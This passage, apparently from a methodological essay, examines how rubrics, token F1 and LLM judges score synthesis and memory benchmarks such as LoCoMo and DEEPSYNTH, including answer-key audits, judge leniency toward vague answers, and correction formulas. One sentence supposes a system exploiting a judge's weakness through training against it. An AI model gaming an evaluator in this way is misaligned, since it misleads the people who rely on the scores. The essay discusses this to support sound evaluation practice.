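Professionals can also write criteria that are too narrow. One PRBench question asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without forced sales. A criterion with the maximum weight of 10 requires the answer to name four specific steps. An answer that names only three gets no credit for that criterion, and neither does one that proposes a different workable plan. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry part of ProfBench because some of its expert criteria were vague or required inconsistent numerical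 precision.

The study by Tkachenko and colleagues also gives some indirect evidence about coverage. They built a program that generates rubrics, then used its rubrics and expert-written ones to rank the same eight answers to each question, with GPT-5 mini as the judge for both. The average rank correlation over four benchmarks was only 0.43, ranging from 0.39 on two of them to 0.52 on PRBench. Since the answers and the judge were the same, most of the difference must come from the criteria and their weights. A sensible-looking rubric can therefore produce a very different ranking from an expert-written one. This doesn't show that the expert rubrics are incomplete, since the generated ones may simply be worse. All eight answers also came from capable models and may have been close in quality, which would make any ranking unstable.

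HealthBench is a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. Tkachenko and colleagues found that answers written by physicians did not score highly on these rubrics, so they decided not to treat those answers as ideal. The physicians may have written hurried or incomplete answers, or the rubrics may reward a long list of precautions that a physician would reasonably leave out. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

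Rubrics that mostly reward the presence of certain content give longer answers more chances to score. In ResearchRubrics, the correlation between length and score was 0.24 to 0.28 for the Google and OpenAI systems. Sharma and colleagues think this mostly reflects useful information, but note that only an experiment that varied length while keeping the information fixed could confirm it or rule it out. Negative criteria can penalize padding, but only the kinds that the rubric's author anticipated.

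Adding more criteria is not enough to fix gaps in a rubric. When Tkachenko and colleagues merged five generated rubrics for each question, the average length rose from 21 to 103 criteria, but the correlation with the expert rubrics rose only from 0.36 to 0.40. Their full method, which included two tests for gaps, reached 0.43 with 32 criteria. In one test, a model wrote a bad answer that the rubric might fail to penalize, and another model looked for the answer's defects. In the other, a model wrote an answer to satisfy every criterion, and a reviewer who had not seen the rubric listed what was still missing. The method turned each gap into a new criterion and later removed misleading criteria.

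Experts could use the same approach on rubrics written by people, by reading an answer that meets every criterion, without seeing the rubric, and saying what is wrong with it. Generating criteria from a single expert answer is a poor substitute. When Tkachenko and colleagues tried this, the criteria tended to turn the expert's particular choices into requirements, which could penalize valid alternatives.

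Another check is to compare the share of rubric points an answer covers with experts' overall preferences. Hwang and colleagues found that the two often differed, partly because experts also weigh qualities the score leaves out.

Broader criteria could credit good points that no one foresaw. The synthesis category in ResearchRubrics includes criteria such as whether an answer identifies overall trends instead of just listing facts. Such a criterion could reward the finding about study length, as long as the judge had the studies and could check it. But broad criteria also require more judgment, which makes them harder to apply consistently. On ResearcherBench, the judges disagreed most about critical analysis.

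## Benchmarks scored both ways

When a benchmark reports two scores for the same answers, readers can check how much its conclusions depend on the scorer. LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, is useful for this because researchers have scored it with both token F1 and model judges, and several groups have since checked its answer key or judges. DEEPSYNTH, a benchmark of 120 web-research tasks written by Paul and colleagues, also has two scores, but its F1 counts correct fields instead of words.

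LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about 10 conversations, each spread over many sessions. The reference answers are often only a word or a short phrase, but Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* that 60.7% of the questions need information from more than one turn of the conversation. Their estimate for HotpotQA, a set of questions designed to require combining facts, is only 17.7%.

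### Three prompts and three F1 scores

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the full conversations, so the results did not depend on a search step. They changed only the prompt with the instructions for answering.

| Answering prompt | Token F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Prompt from the paper on SimpleMem, a memory system | 18.7 |
| Prompt from the original LoCoMo paper | 36.1 |
| Prompt asking for a terse answer | 52.9 |

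They illustrate the cause with a question whose reference answer is "Sweden". The answer "Sweden" scores 1.00. "The country is Sweden" has four words, one of which matches, so it scores 2 / (4 + 1) = 0.40. The SQuAD script would first remove "the", leaving three words and a score of 2 / (3 + 1) = 0.50. Two papers can therefore report different token F1 scores for identical answers if their scripts clean the text differently.

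Chen and colleagues attribute the whole 34-point difference between the prompts to wordiness. This is probably close to right, since F1 caps the score of any answer much longer than its reference. But they report no judge scores for the three runs, and a terse prompt might also change how often a model is right.

### Memory systems under both scores

Most papers that use LoCoMo compare memory systems, which store a conversation and retrieve parts of it when asked a question. In *A-TMA*, Shi, Tang and Tung (2026) scored several of these systems with both token F1 and a judge, Llama 3.3 70B. A-TMA is their add-on that labels stored facts as current or outdated.

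| Memory system | Token F1 | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AriadneMem | 22.4 | 26.4% |
| Graphiti/Zep with A-TMA | 15.6 | 46.2% |
| SeCom | 15.2 | 40.3% |
| M+ | 13.5 | 32.4% |
| MemoryLLM | 13.4 | 31.4% |
| InsideOut with A-TMA | 13.4 | 35.6% |
| Graphiti/Zep | 8.1 | 38.1% |
| AtomMem | 6.7 | 30.8% |
| InsideOut | 4.3 | 31.3% |
| Mem0 | 3.0 | 56.8% |

The table omits another system, A-Mem, because its results do not seem to cover the full benchmark. Its judged accuracies, 0.4700 alone and 0.5013 with A-TMA, do not match any whole number of correct answers out of 1,986, but they do match 180 and 192 out of 383.

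The system with the highest F1 has the lowest judged accuracy, and the system with the lowest F1 has the highest judged accuracy. Spearman's rho between the two scores is −0.10. Without AriadneMem and Mem0 it would be 0.76, so most of the disagreement comes from these two systems. The disagreement still matters to someone choosing a memory system, because each of the two ranks first on one of the scores.

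The highest and lowest F1 scores in the table differ by 19 points, much less than the 34 points Chen and colleagues gained by changing a prompt. The comparison is rough because the studies used different answering models. Still, a difference in F1 between two memory systems means little unless both used the same answering prompt.

The choice of scorer also affects one of Shi and colleagues' main claims. They report in their abstract that A-TMA raised the F1 of Graphiti/Zep on questions about time from 0.03 to 0.17. On the same questions, judged accuracy fell from 37% to 32%. The add-on may have made the answers shorter, or brought their date format closer to that of the references, without making more of them correct.

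On LoCoMo's adversarial questions, where declining to answer can be the right response, Mem0 has an F1 of 0.0045, while the judge accepted 59% of its answers. Token F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer, and a system can decline in many different words, so an acceptable refusal may score near zero.

Mem0's results on questions about time are harder to believe. The judge accepted 74% of its answers, twice the share of the next system, although their F1 was only 0.017. *LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tested Mem0 on LoCoMo questions about time, with a much larger answering model, and the judge in that study accepted only 15% of the answers, the lowest share for any system tested. That judge was too strict with Mem0 overall, which could explain part of the gap, and the two studies used different samples of questions. But Shi and colleagues' judge may also have been too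 lenient. Reading a few dozen of Mem0's answers would probably show whether it was.

### Errors in the answer key

The most critical check of LoCoMo is *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), which Penfield Labs published on its own Substack without naming individual authors. The audit covered 1,540 questions, apparently all those outside the adversarial category, and found 99 faulty references (6.4%). It comes with a list of the errors and the scripts, so others can repeat the work.

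One reference answer identifies a car as a "Ferrari 488 GTB". In the conversation, the speaker only calls it "this beauty", and the caption of the attached picture describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in a search phrase for finding a stock photo, and memory systems never receive that phrase. In another case, someone says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the answer key gives Sunday's date instead. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

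The answer "a red sports car" has a token F1 of 0 against the reference "Ferrari 488 GTB", and a judge that follows the reference would also reject it. Penfield Labs calculates that a system with no errors would score about 93.6%.

Yu and colleagues found a similar error rate. Three annotators reviewed 314 questions from the last two conversations, again excluding the adversarial ones, and identified 19 faulty references (6.1%). The faults were also similar, including wrong people, wrong dates and claims about time that the conversation does not support. The two audits share some questions, so they are not independent samples, but their agreement makes both more credible.

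### A judge that accepted vague answers

Penfield Labs also tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge, using the settings and prompts from published LoCoMo evaluations. Penfield Labs generated a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for each of the 1,540 questions, and the judge accepted 62.8% of them.

The judge did much better on answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, catching about 89% of them. The 62.8% seems to describe vague answers, since Penfield Labs reports that nearly two thirds of these passed. In an invented example, a question asks where a speaker's sister moved, and the reference answer is "Lisbon". "She moved to Madrid" is a specific error. "She moved abroad to start a new job" is vague. It may be true, but it does not answer the question.

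Vague answers matter for memory systems because a poor search often finds the right conversation but misses the detail. They matter for synthesis too, since a system that hasn't understood its sources can still write a plausible sentence on the topic. Unlike the judge, token F1 would give both wrong answers about Lisbon a 0.

The judge's 63% acceptance rate applies only to vague wrong answers, so it changes a comparison only if the systems give such answers at different rates. Penfield Labs therefore goes too far when it concludes that readers cannot interpret score differences smaller than this rate. Suppose two systems each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts all correct answers, 11% of specific wrong answers and 63% of vague ones. If one system gives 35 specific wrong answers and 5 vague ones, it scores about 67. If the other gives 5 specific and 35 vague, it scores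 about 83. With the same mix of wrong answers, both would get the same score.

### Human checks of real answers

Yu and colleagues examined a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using its verdicts on actual answers from memory systems and comparison methods. Three annotators reviewed every verdict and settled disagreements by majority vote. They did the same for LongMemEval, another benchmark about long conversations.

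| Result of the human check | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts checked | 3,768 | 1,300 |
| Right answers that the judge rejected | 293 | 18 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepted | 1 | 16 |
| Agreement with the annotators | 92.2% | 97.4% |

The corrected scores suggest that roughly 1,300 of the LoCoMo answers were wrong and that the judge accepted only one of them. It also rejected about 12% of the right answers. On LongMemEval, the same judge accepted about 5% of wrong answers and rejected about 2% of right ones. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a judge model will be equally strict on different benchmarks. Yu and colleagues used each benchmark's official judge prompt, so differences between the prompts may explain part of the change.

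Many of the rejected answers had the right content in a slightly different form. For example, the judge treated "3" and "3 weddings" as different answers and often failed to match "last week" to the date in the reference. In other cases, it missed a correct answer because a cautious remark such as "no exact date is given" came later in the reply.

The judge's errors affected some methods more than others. It rejected 36 correct answers from LightMem but only 13 from NanoMemory. Correcting these errors reversed a close ranking. NanoMemory's accuracy was originally 0.68, slightly ahead of two simple retrieval methods at 0.67 and 0.66. After correction, NanoMemory scored 0.72 and both simple methods scored 0.74.

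The annotators could see the judge's verdict while they reviewed it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller check of their own judge by hiding its labels and the names of the systems from the annotator. The annotator graded 100 answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Half came from LoCoMo and half from LTP, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues built to test facts that change over time.

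On LoCoMo, the annotator and the judge chose the same label for 72% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.58. On LTP they agreed on 88%. Most disagreements concerned partial credit, especially for relative dates and for answers that named the right thing but omitted a required detail. If correct and partially correct count as one category, agreement over all 100 answers rises to 93%. Even if all seven remaining disagreements were on LoCoMo, agreement there would be 86%.

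The check suggests that the judge is reliable on clearly right and clearly wrong answers, but it is weaker evidence for synthesis answers, which often deserve partial credit. It also does not show how often the judge accepted a wrong answer, so the judge may have been too lenient toward Mem0.

### Why the tests give such different results

One study found a judge accepting 63% of wrong answers and another found a judge accepting one in 1,300, mainly because the wrong answers were different. Penfield Labs wrote answers to exploit a suspected weakness, so its result shows how the judge treats such answers when they occur. Yu and colleagues measured errors on the answers that systems happened to give, which may have included very few vague ones.

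Their answering prompt probably helped. It told the model to be concise and to say what was missing, rather than invent facts, when the stored information was insufficient. A judge can easily reject an answer that admits it lacks the information. A system that invents an answer instead would presumably produce more of the kind that GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted.

The studies also used different models as judges, and possibly different prompts. Chen and colleagues warn that a lenient judge prompt can reverse the ranking of methods on questions about conversations, so they used a strict one. Comparing the studies therefore does not show how much of the 63% comes from the wording of the answers and how much from the judge. Having DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade Penfield Labs' vague answers would help separate the two causes, as would having people check GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on real answers.

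Both kinds of test are worth running. Checking real answers shows how accurate the current scores are, but the result can go out of date when a new system makes different mistakes. Testing with deliberately wrong answers can reveal a weakness before any system exploits it, whether by accident or through training against the judge.

### The same system in two papers

A judge's strictness can also explain why two papers report different scores for the same system. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 62.0% for LightMem on LoCoMo, while Yu and colleagues report 47%. Both used Qwen3-32B to build the memory and answer the questions. For Mem-T, which has its own trained 4-billion-parameter model, the figures are 66.5% and 57%.

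After Yu and colleagues corrected their judge's errors, LightMem rose to 58% and Mem-T to 64%, which closed about three quarters of each gap. The close match may be partly luck, because the papers used different judges and different samples of questions, and no one has corrected Chen and colleagues' scores in the same way. Still, it suggests that the uncorrected figures differ mostly because the judges do.

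Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in the LLM Era*, make the general complaint that researchers had not systematically compared memory methods under the same experimental settings. Penfield Labs asks papers to publish the answering prompt, the judge model and its prompt, the number of runs, and how much scores varied between runs. Readers could then see when a comparison is unsafe, though old scores would still not be comparable.

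### Correct fields in DEEPSYNTH

In one DEEPSYNTH task, the system must identify the countries outside the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN whose visitor numbers to Singapore had recovered by 2023 to at least 95% of their 2019 level, and the main reason their people traveled there. It has to find and combine the figures, then return the results as name-value pairs, which F1 counts.

Paul and colleagues also report exact match, which requires every pair to be correct, and a more tolerant judge score. The judge can accept small differences in wording and numerical errors of about 1% to 5.5%. Suppose a reference contains a country, a recovery rate of 97.0% and the reason "tourism". An answer with the right country and reason but a rate of 96.5% gets two of the three pairs right, so its F1 is 0.67 and its exact match is 0. The judge might still accept it in full.

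The table shows the eight systems with a judge score above 0. OWL and Smolagent are frameworks that let a model search the web and run code, and the model's name follows the framework's. The last column is the judge score multiplied by 120, the number of tasks.

| System | F1 on fields | Judge score | Equivalent number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 8.97 | 17.5% | 21 |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 8.70 | 6.67% | 8 |
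| Smolagent, GPT-5 | 6.42 | 2.5% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.25 | 5.0% | 6 |
| OWL, GPT-4.1 | 5.41 | 12.5% | 15 |
| Smolagent, GPT-4.1 | 3.75 | 7.5% | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Chat | 3.23 | 2.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Reasoner | 2.80 | 6.67% | 8 |

Paul and colleagues describe the judge score as an average precision, but every score corresponds to a whole number of tasks passed, which suggests that the judge gave each answer a pass or fail, with no partial credit.

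o3-deep-research ranked first on both scores, but much of the remaining order differed. Smolagent with GPT-5 had a higher F1 than OWL, but the judge accepted the equivalent of 3 answers from Smolagent and 15 from OWL. In Smolagent, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised F1 from 3.75 to 6.42 but reduced the number of accepted answers from 9 to 3. DeepSeek-R1-Reasoner had the lowest F1 of the 12 systems tested, but as many accepted answers as GPT-5.2-Pro, whose F1 was three times as high.

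OWL and Smolagent with GPT-5 each had only two exactly correct answers, so OWL's lead under the judge comes almost entirely from answers that differed in some way from the reference. On a smaller development set, Paul and colleagues found that judge scores were generally higher than F1, usually because a number was not precise enough or an answer had the wrong structure. This supports the judge's tolerance in general but doesn't show whether the judge was right about OWL's particular answers. A person could check all 15 in an afternoon.

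The 12-task gap between OWL and Smolagent with GPT-5 is probably too large to be due to the choice of tasks alone. If the two sets of results were independent, the 10-point difference would have a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 16.5 points. The F1 gap in the other direction is much weaker evidence because it is only about 1 point. If all tasks counted equally, one more perfect answer would be worth 0.83 points.

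Each result in the table also comes from one attempt per task, and repeated attempts can differ a lot. On the development set, which seems to have 40 tasks, Smolagent with GPT-4.1 gave at least one acceptable answer in five attempts on about a quarter of the tasks. When Paul and colleagues took the most common of the five answers, only 5% were acceptable. A second run could therefore reorder systems that are a few tasks apart.

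A system may score low on DEEPSYNTH because it failed to find the evidence, not because it is bad at synthesis. In 32 of OWL's failed tasks, two annotators found 16 errors in reasoning about the evidence and 15 in finding it, and some tasks had more than one kind of error. Neither F1 nor the judge score separates these causes. The runs date from August 2025 and February 2026, so the scores don't show what newer models can do.

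### Refusals and lucky matches

Some scoring problems affect both word overlap and model judges. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of giving a model evidence from 11 research papers. In the long-context condition, the model received the papers in full. In the retrieval condition, it received only the paragraphs that a similarity search selected. A judge scored the answers to 50 questions, 12 of which had no answer in the papers.

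On the 38 answerable questions, all five models in the comparison did better with the full papers than with three retrieved paragraphs. The table compares the full papers with the better of two retrieval methods.

| Model | Full papers | Best retrieval | Gap in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.566 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.539 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.539 | 4.5 |
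| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.553 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 3 |

The last column multiplies each gap by 38, and the half question reflects partial credit. The gaps are small in absolute terms but are all in the same direction. Banerjee and colleagues found larger gaps in that direction when three open models answered 200 questions.

The advantage almost disappeared when the average covered all 50 questions. Models often declined to answer when the search missed the relevant paragraph. They declined 24% to 40% of the answerable questions in the retrieval condition, compared with 13% to 18% with the full papers. Declining was the correct response to the other 12 questions, which were unanswerable, so the tendency to decline that came from poor search raised the retrieval condition's score on them.

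A system that always answered "unanswerable" would score 24% on this set under a judge, and the same under token F1 if the references used that word. LoCoMo has a similar weakness, since its adversarial questions seem to make up about 22% of the total. Reporting separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would solve the problem under either scorer.

A model can also give the right answer without using the evidence, which scoring the answer alone does not detect. Banerjee and colleagues therefore asked models to cite the lines that supported their answers. In one test, they hid two related facts in a long text, such as that Stuart is vegan and that a certain dish contains fish, and asked who could not eat the dish. GLM-5.2 named the right person 79% of the time, and 73% of the time it also cited the right lines. GPT-OSS-120B named the right person 28% of the time, and only 8%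 of the time did it also cite the right lines, so most of its correct answers lacked the right citations.

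## From a score to a claim that one system is better

A benchmark score is usually evidence for a larger claim, such as that one system is better at synthesis than another. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning people attach to a score rather than of the test.

Messick describes two main ways in which an interpretation of a score can fail. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure, as a rubric does when it gives no credit for an unexpected insight. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary for reasons unrelated to the ability. In the FinMMEval competition, for example, the label "News Evidence:" raised scores without improving the answers. Whether token F1's penalty for long answers is irrelevant in this sense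 depends on whether the benchmark is meant to reward brevity, and Messick warns that such questions are often contentious.

### Four steps from an answer to a ranking

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats validation as an argument in which researchers state the claims they want to base on a score, then check the assumptions behind each one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts this approach to machine-learning benchmarks. In this version, researchers should narrow a claim and check it again if the evidence supports only part of it.

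The claim that one system is better at synthesis than another needs four steps.

| Step | What has to be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| From answer to score | Better answers get higher scores | An answer that reverses the reference's conclusion gets a token F1 of 0.89 |
| From sample to task | The questions represent the task, and there are enough of them | LoCoMo's 1,986 questions cover only 10 conversations |
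| From score to ability | The score reflects synthesis and not some other skill | A system scores low because its search failed |
| From difference to ranking | Scoring errors do not favor one system | A judge is more lenient toward one system's typical mistakes |

Token F1 is weakest at the first step, because word overlap is weak evidence that a long answer is right. Model judges are much better at that step and probably weakest at the last one, because their errors depend on the kind of mistake a system makes, and this dependence isn't visible from the scores alone. Rubrics are weakest at the third step, since an answer can meet every criterion and still be a poor synthesis.

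The second step depends on the questions, so changing the scorer cannot fix it. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify it: the test data are independent of the systems, the items are independent draws from one population, and the sample is large enough. Questions about the same conversation are not independent draws, so LoCoMo's effective sample is smaller than its 1,986 questions.

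### Correcting a score for judge errors

Suppose a judge accepts a share s of a system's right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, so f is the false acceptance rate. If the system's true accuracy is t, the judge's observed pass rate q is:

q = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (q − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. The formula works only if s is larger than f. Researchers estimate both rates by having people grade some of the answers the judge graded.

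In an invented example, System A answers 60% of questions correctly, and its wrong answers contain specific errors, such as a wrong name. System B answers 50% correctly, and its wrong answers are vague. The judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both systems, 11% of A's wrong answers, and 63% of B's. The last two rates are those that Penfield Labs found for specific and vague wrong answers.

- System A's pass rate is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.11 × 0.40 = 0.61.
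- System B's pass rate is 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.63 × 0.50 = 0.79.

B appears to lead by 18 points, although it is really 10 points behind.

Applying one correction to both systems can't fix this, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same positive number, which preserves their order. If people check equal numbers of wrong answers from A and B, they will find an average f of about 0.37. The corrected accuracies are then 0.42 for A and 0.72 for B, so B's false lead grows to 30 points.

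Separate corrections give the right accuracies, 0.60 and 0.50, but they make B's accuracy much less certain. The formula divides A's sampling error by 0.84 and B's by 0.32, which roughly triples B's error. With 1,000 answers, B's 95% interval grows from ±0.025 to ±0.08, even if the researcher knows s and f exactly. If the researcher estimates them from 200 hand-graded answers, half of them correct, the interval grows to about ±0.18.

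*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of the same problem. It compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was ahead by 0.048. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (s − f = 0.09) than for Qwen (s − f = 0.38).

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
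|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| One shared correction | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Separate corrections | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |

The shared correction put the systems in the wrong order, with an interval narrow enough to look convincing. The interval from the separate corrections includes the truth, but also almost any other result.

Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each system and the difference between the two values. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but a shared correction can mislead even without one. On mathematics questions, the two values were not reliably different and the systems were nearly tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 0.089, with an interval that excluded zero.

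### The same problem with token F1

The formula for q also works for token F1 if s is the average F1 of a system's right answers and f is the average F1 of its wrong ones. Both averages depend on answer length. Suppose every reference has 20 words, right answers contain 15 of them, and wrong answers contain 8. System A writes 60 words per answer and System B writes 20. As before, A is right 60% of the time and B is right 50% of the time.

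| | System A, 60 words | System B, 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of a right answer | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| F1 of a wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average F1 | 0.305 | 0.575 |

B's wrong answers score higher than A's right ones, so B would outscore A even if B were always wrong and A always right. Correcting both systems' scores with the averages of s and f would give A an accuracy of 0.02 and B an accuracy of 1.05, which is impossible.

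Comparing the answer lengths is enough to reveal this problem, whereas finding out that a judge is lenient toward vague answers takes human grading.

### Errors that follow the comparison

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact rule for how far scoring errors distort a comparison:

error in the measured difference = net error on A − net error on B

The net error is the share of all answers that the judge wrongly passes minus the share it wrongly fails. In the example with the judge, it is 0.014 for A and 0.29 for B. The difference of −0.276 turns A's true lead of 0.10 into an apparent deficit of 0.176.

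Crayton compared prompts instead of systems, but the arithmetic is the same. Six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists under six prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer, which combined rules with a model judge, labeled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. Crayton compared these labels with those of another model, Mistral Large 3.

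Over 288 replies, the scorer's F1 as a classifier was 0.916, which most papers would report as good validation. But its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Each prompt had only 48 replies, so some of this range may be due to chance, and a test for differences between the prompts was inconclusive (p = 0.105).

A larger check used the same 300 model-question pairs under each of four prompts. Compared with a neutral prompt, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points when measured with the scorer, but by only 2.3 points when measured with Mistral, with an interval that included zero. The scorer had overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction, so uneven errors do not always overturn a result.

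Crayton also tried separate corrections on one of those two comparisons and got an estimate of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, so 48 graded replies per prompt were far too few. The study has no human labels, and Mistral's verdicts may also contain errors.

Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, describes a more serious case, which led him to withdraw a published claim. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and one had instructions that named the wrong destination. Rodrigues had reported that the error spread through the team when every agent's output went to its teammates. In a later version of the experiment, the hallucination rate, as scored by the judge, rose from 0.289 without sharing to 0.554 with it.

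The judge's prompt instructed it to flag any statement incompatible with a fact. A teammate that wrote "the booking agent says Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" would count as hallucinating, even though it had caught the error. Sharing outputs, the treatment under study, gave teammates more errors to report and so increased the judge's mistakes.

Rodrigues had three other models label 1,832 saved outputs, at a cost of US$2.71, to separate wrong values that an output asserted from those it attributed to another source. Asserted errors changed by −0.021, with an interval from −0.046 to 0.004. Of 50 teammate outputs under sharing, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none asserted it.

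In later runs with 40 new trials per condition, asserted errors fell by 0.051 when both judges had to agree and rose by 0.016 when either judge's verdict was enough. No person has checked the labels yet, so it is safer to conclude that the original evidence that errors spread no longer holds up than that sharing is harmless.

Synthesis answers could easily cause the same problem. A good answer may report that one study found higher test scores everywhere and then explain why two better studies found otherwise. A judge that checks only for statements contradicting the reference could mark that answer down, and systems that discuss conflicting evidence would be marked down most often.

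### Why a reliability coefficient is not enough

Some researchers report a reliability coefficient for their judge, which is convenient because it needs no human grades. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why the coefficient doesn't help with the correction. He wrote 210 short science answers, each containing a known subset of ten checklist points. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked them, and 180 of its replies were readable.

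KR-20, a common coefficient, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a value of 0.52 here doesn't indicate a poor judge. In simulations with Claude's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

Two other statistics had similar problems. A perfect scorer got only 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index and 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy. Claude's pass-or-fail decisions were actually right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the pass mark.

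The correction needs s and f, which Zhu could calculate only because he knew the correct verdicts. Claude wrongly accepted 10.4% of absent points and wrongly rejected 0.1% of present ones. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a comparison could go wrong if two systems differed mainly on those lines. Zhu recommends also calculating any reliability coefficient on the correct verdicts, to show what value a perfect judge would get.

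### Combining human and judge grades

Prediction-powered inference combines a small human-graded sample with a judge's grades for many more answers:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the sample)

If the judge gives the other answers higher grades than it gives the sample, the sample was probably a little worse than usual, so the formula raises the human average. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. In PPI++, the version Fiedler tested, λ approaches zero if the judge's grades are uninformative, which leaves the human average almost unchanged.

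The table applies this to Systems A and B from the judge example. The judge grades 1,000 answers from each, and both people and the judge grade another 200 from each. The intervals assume that the two systems' results are independent.

| Method | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.03 | −0.18 ± 0.04 |
| Separate corrections | 0.60 ± 0.06 | 0.50 ± 0.18 | 0.10 ± 0.19 |
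| Human grades alone | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.10 ± 0.10 |
| Human and judge grades combined | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.10 ± 0.08 |

For B, separate correction is much worse than ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 human grades. Combining the human and judge grades helps a lot for A but hardly at all for B, because the judge's verdicts on B's answers carry little information.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction formula beats human grading alone, assuming unlimited judge grades. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time for the formula to do better. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

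The correction formula has an advantage when the graded sample is unusual, such as when researchers choose equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains unbiased if s and f are the same in the sample as in the benchmark, while the basic form of prediction-powered inference becomes biased because it needs a sample that represents the system's answers on the benchmark.

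Combining grades can still misestimate the gap between systems, even with separate samples for each system. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 0.149, when the true lead was 0.048. The interval, 0.059 to 0.237, narrowly excluded the true value.

The method also treats the human grades as correct, so it repeats any mistake the graders share, but with a narrower interval. The same happens if their instructions are wrong. Graders told to flag every contradiction would have agreed with Rodrigues' first judge, and no correction would have revealed the problem. Grading more answers also cannot make up for unrepresentative questions.

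A sample chosen for its difficult cases can also give misleading error rates. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.669 on replies he selected partly because they were hard to score, and 0.916 on the balanced sample. A correction for the whole benchmark should therefore not use error rates from difficult cases.

### What a benchmark report needs to state

Fiedler, Crayton and Zhu each propose a reporting checklist. Together with the problems above, they suggest that a report comparing two systems should include:

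- The exact claim, including the ability in question and the kinds of question it covers.
- The number of questions, how the researchers chose them, and how many separate documents or conversations they come from.
- The prompt that each system received and the average length of its answers.
- The scoring script, or the judge's model version, prompt and settings, and the rule for unreadable verdicts.
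- The size of the human-graded sample for each system, how the researchers drew it, what the graders saw, and how often they agreed.
- For each system, the number of right and wrong answers that the judge accepted and rejected. Readers can calculate s and f from these four counts. For token F1, the equivalent is the average score of right answers and of wrong ones.
- The difference between the systems under both the automatic scorer and the human grades, on the same questions, with intervals and an explanation of any correction.
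- The answers themselves, along with every verdict. Rodrigues could not re-score his first experiment because he had saved only the judge's summaries.

The human-graded sample is the main expense. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two false positive rates of around 20% to 30% takes about 292 negative cases per condition, or here, 292 wrong answers from each system. Benchmark developers who cannot afford this can still grade a smaller sample from each system and claim only what the resulting interval supports.
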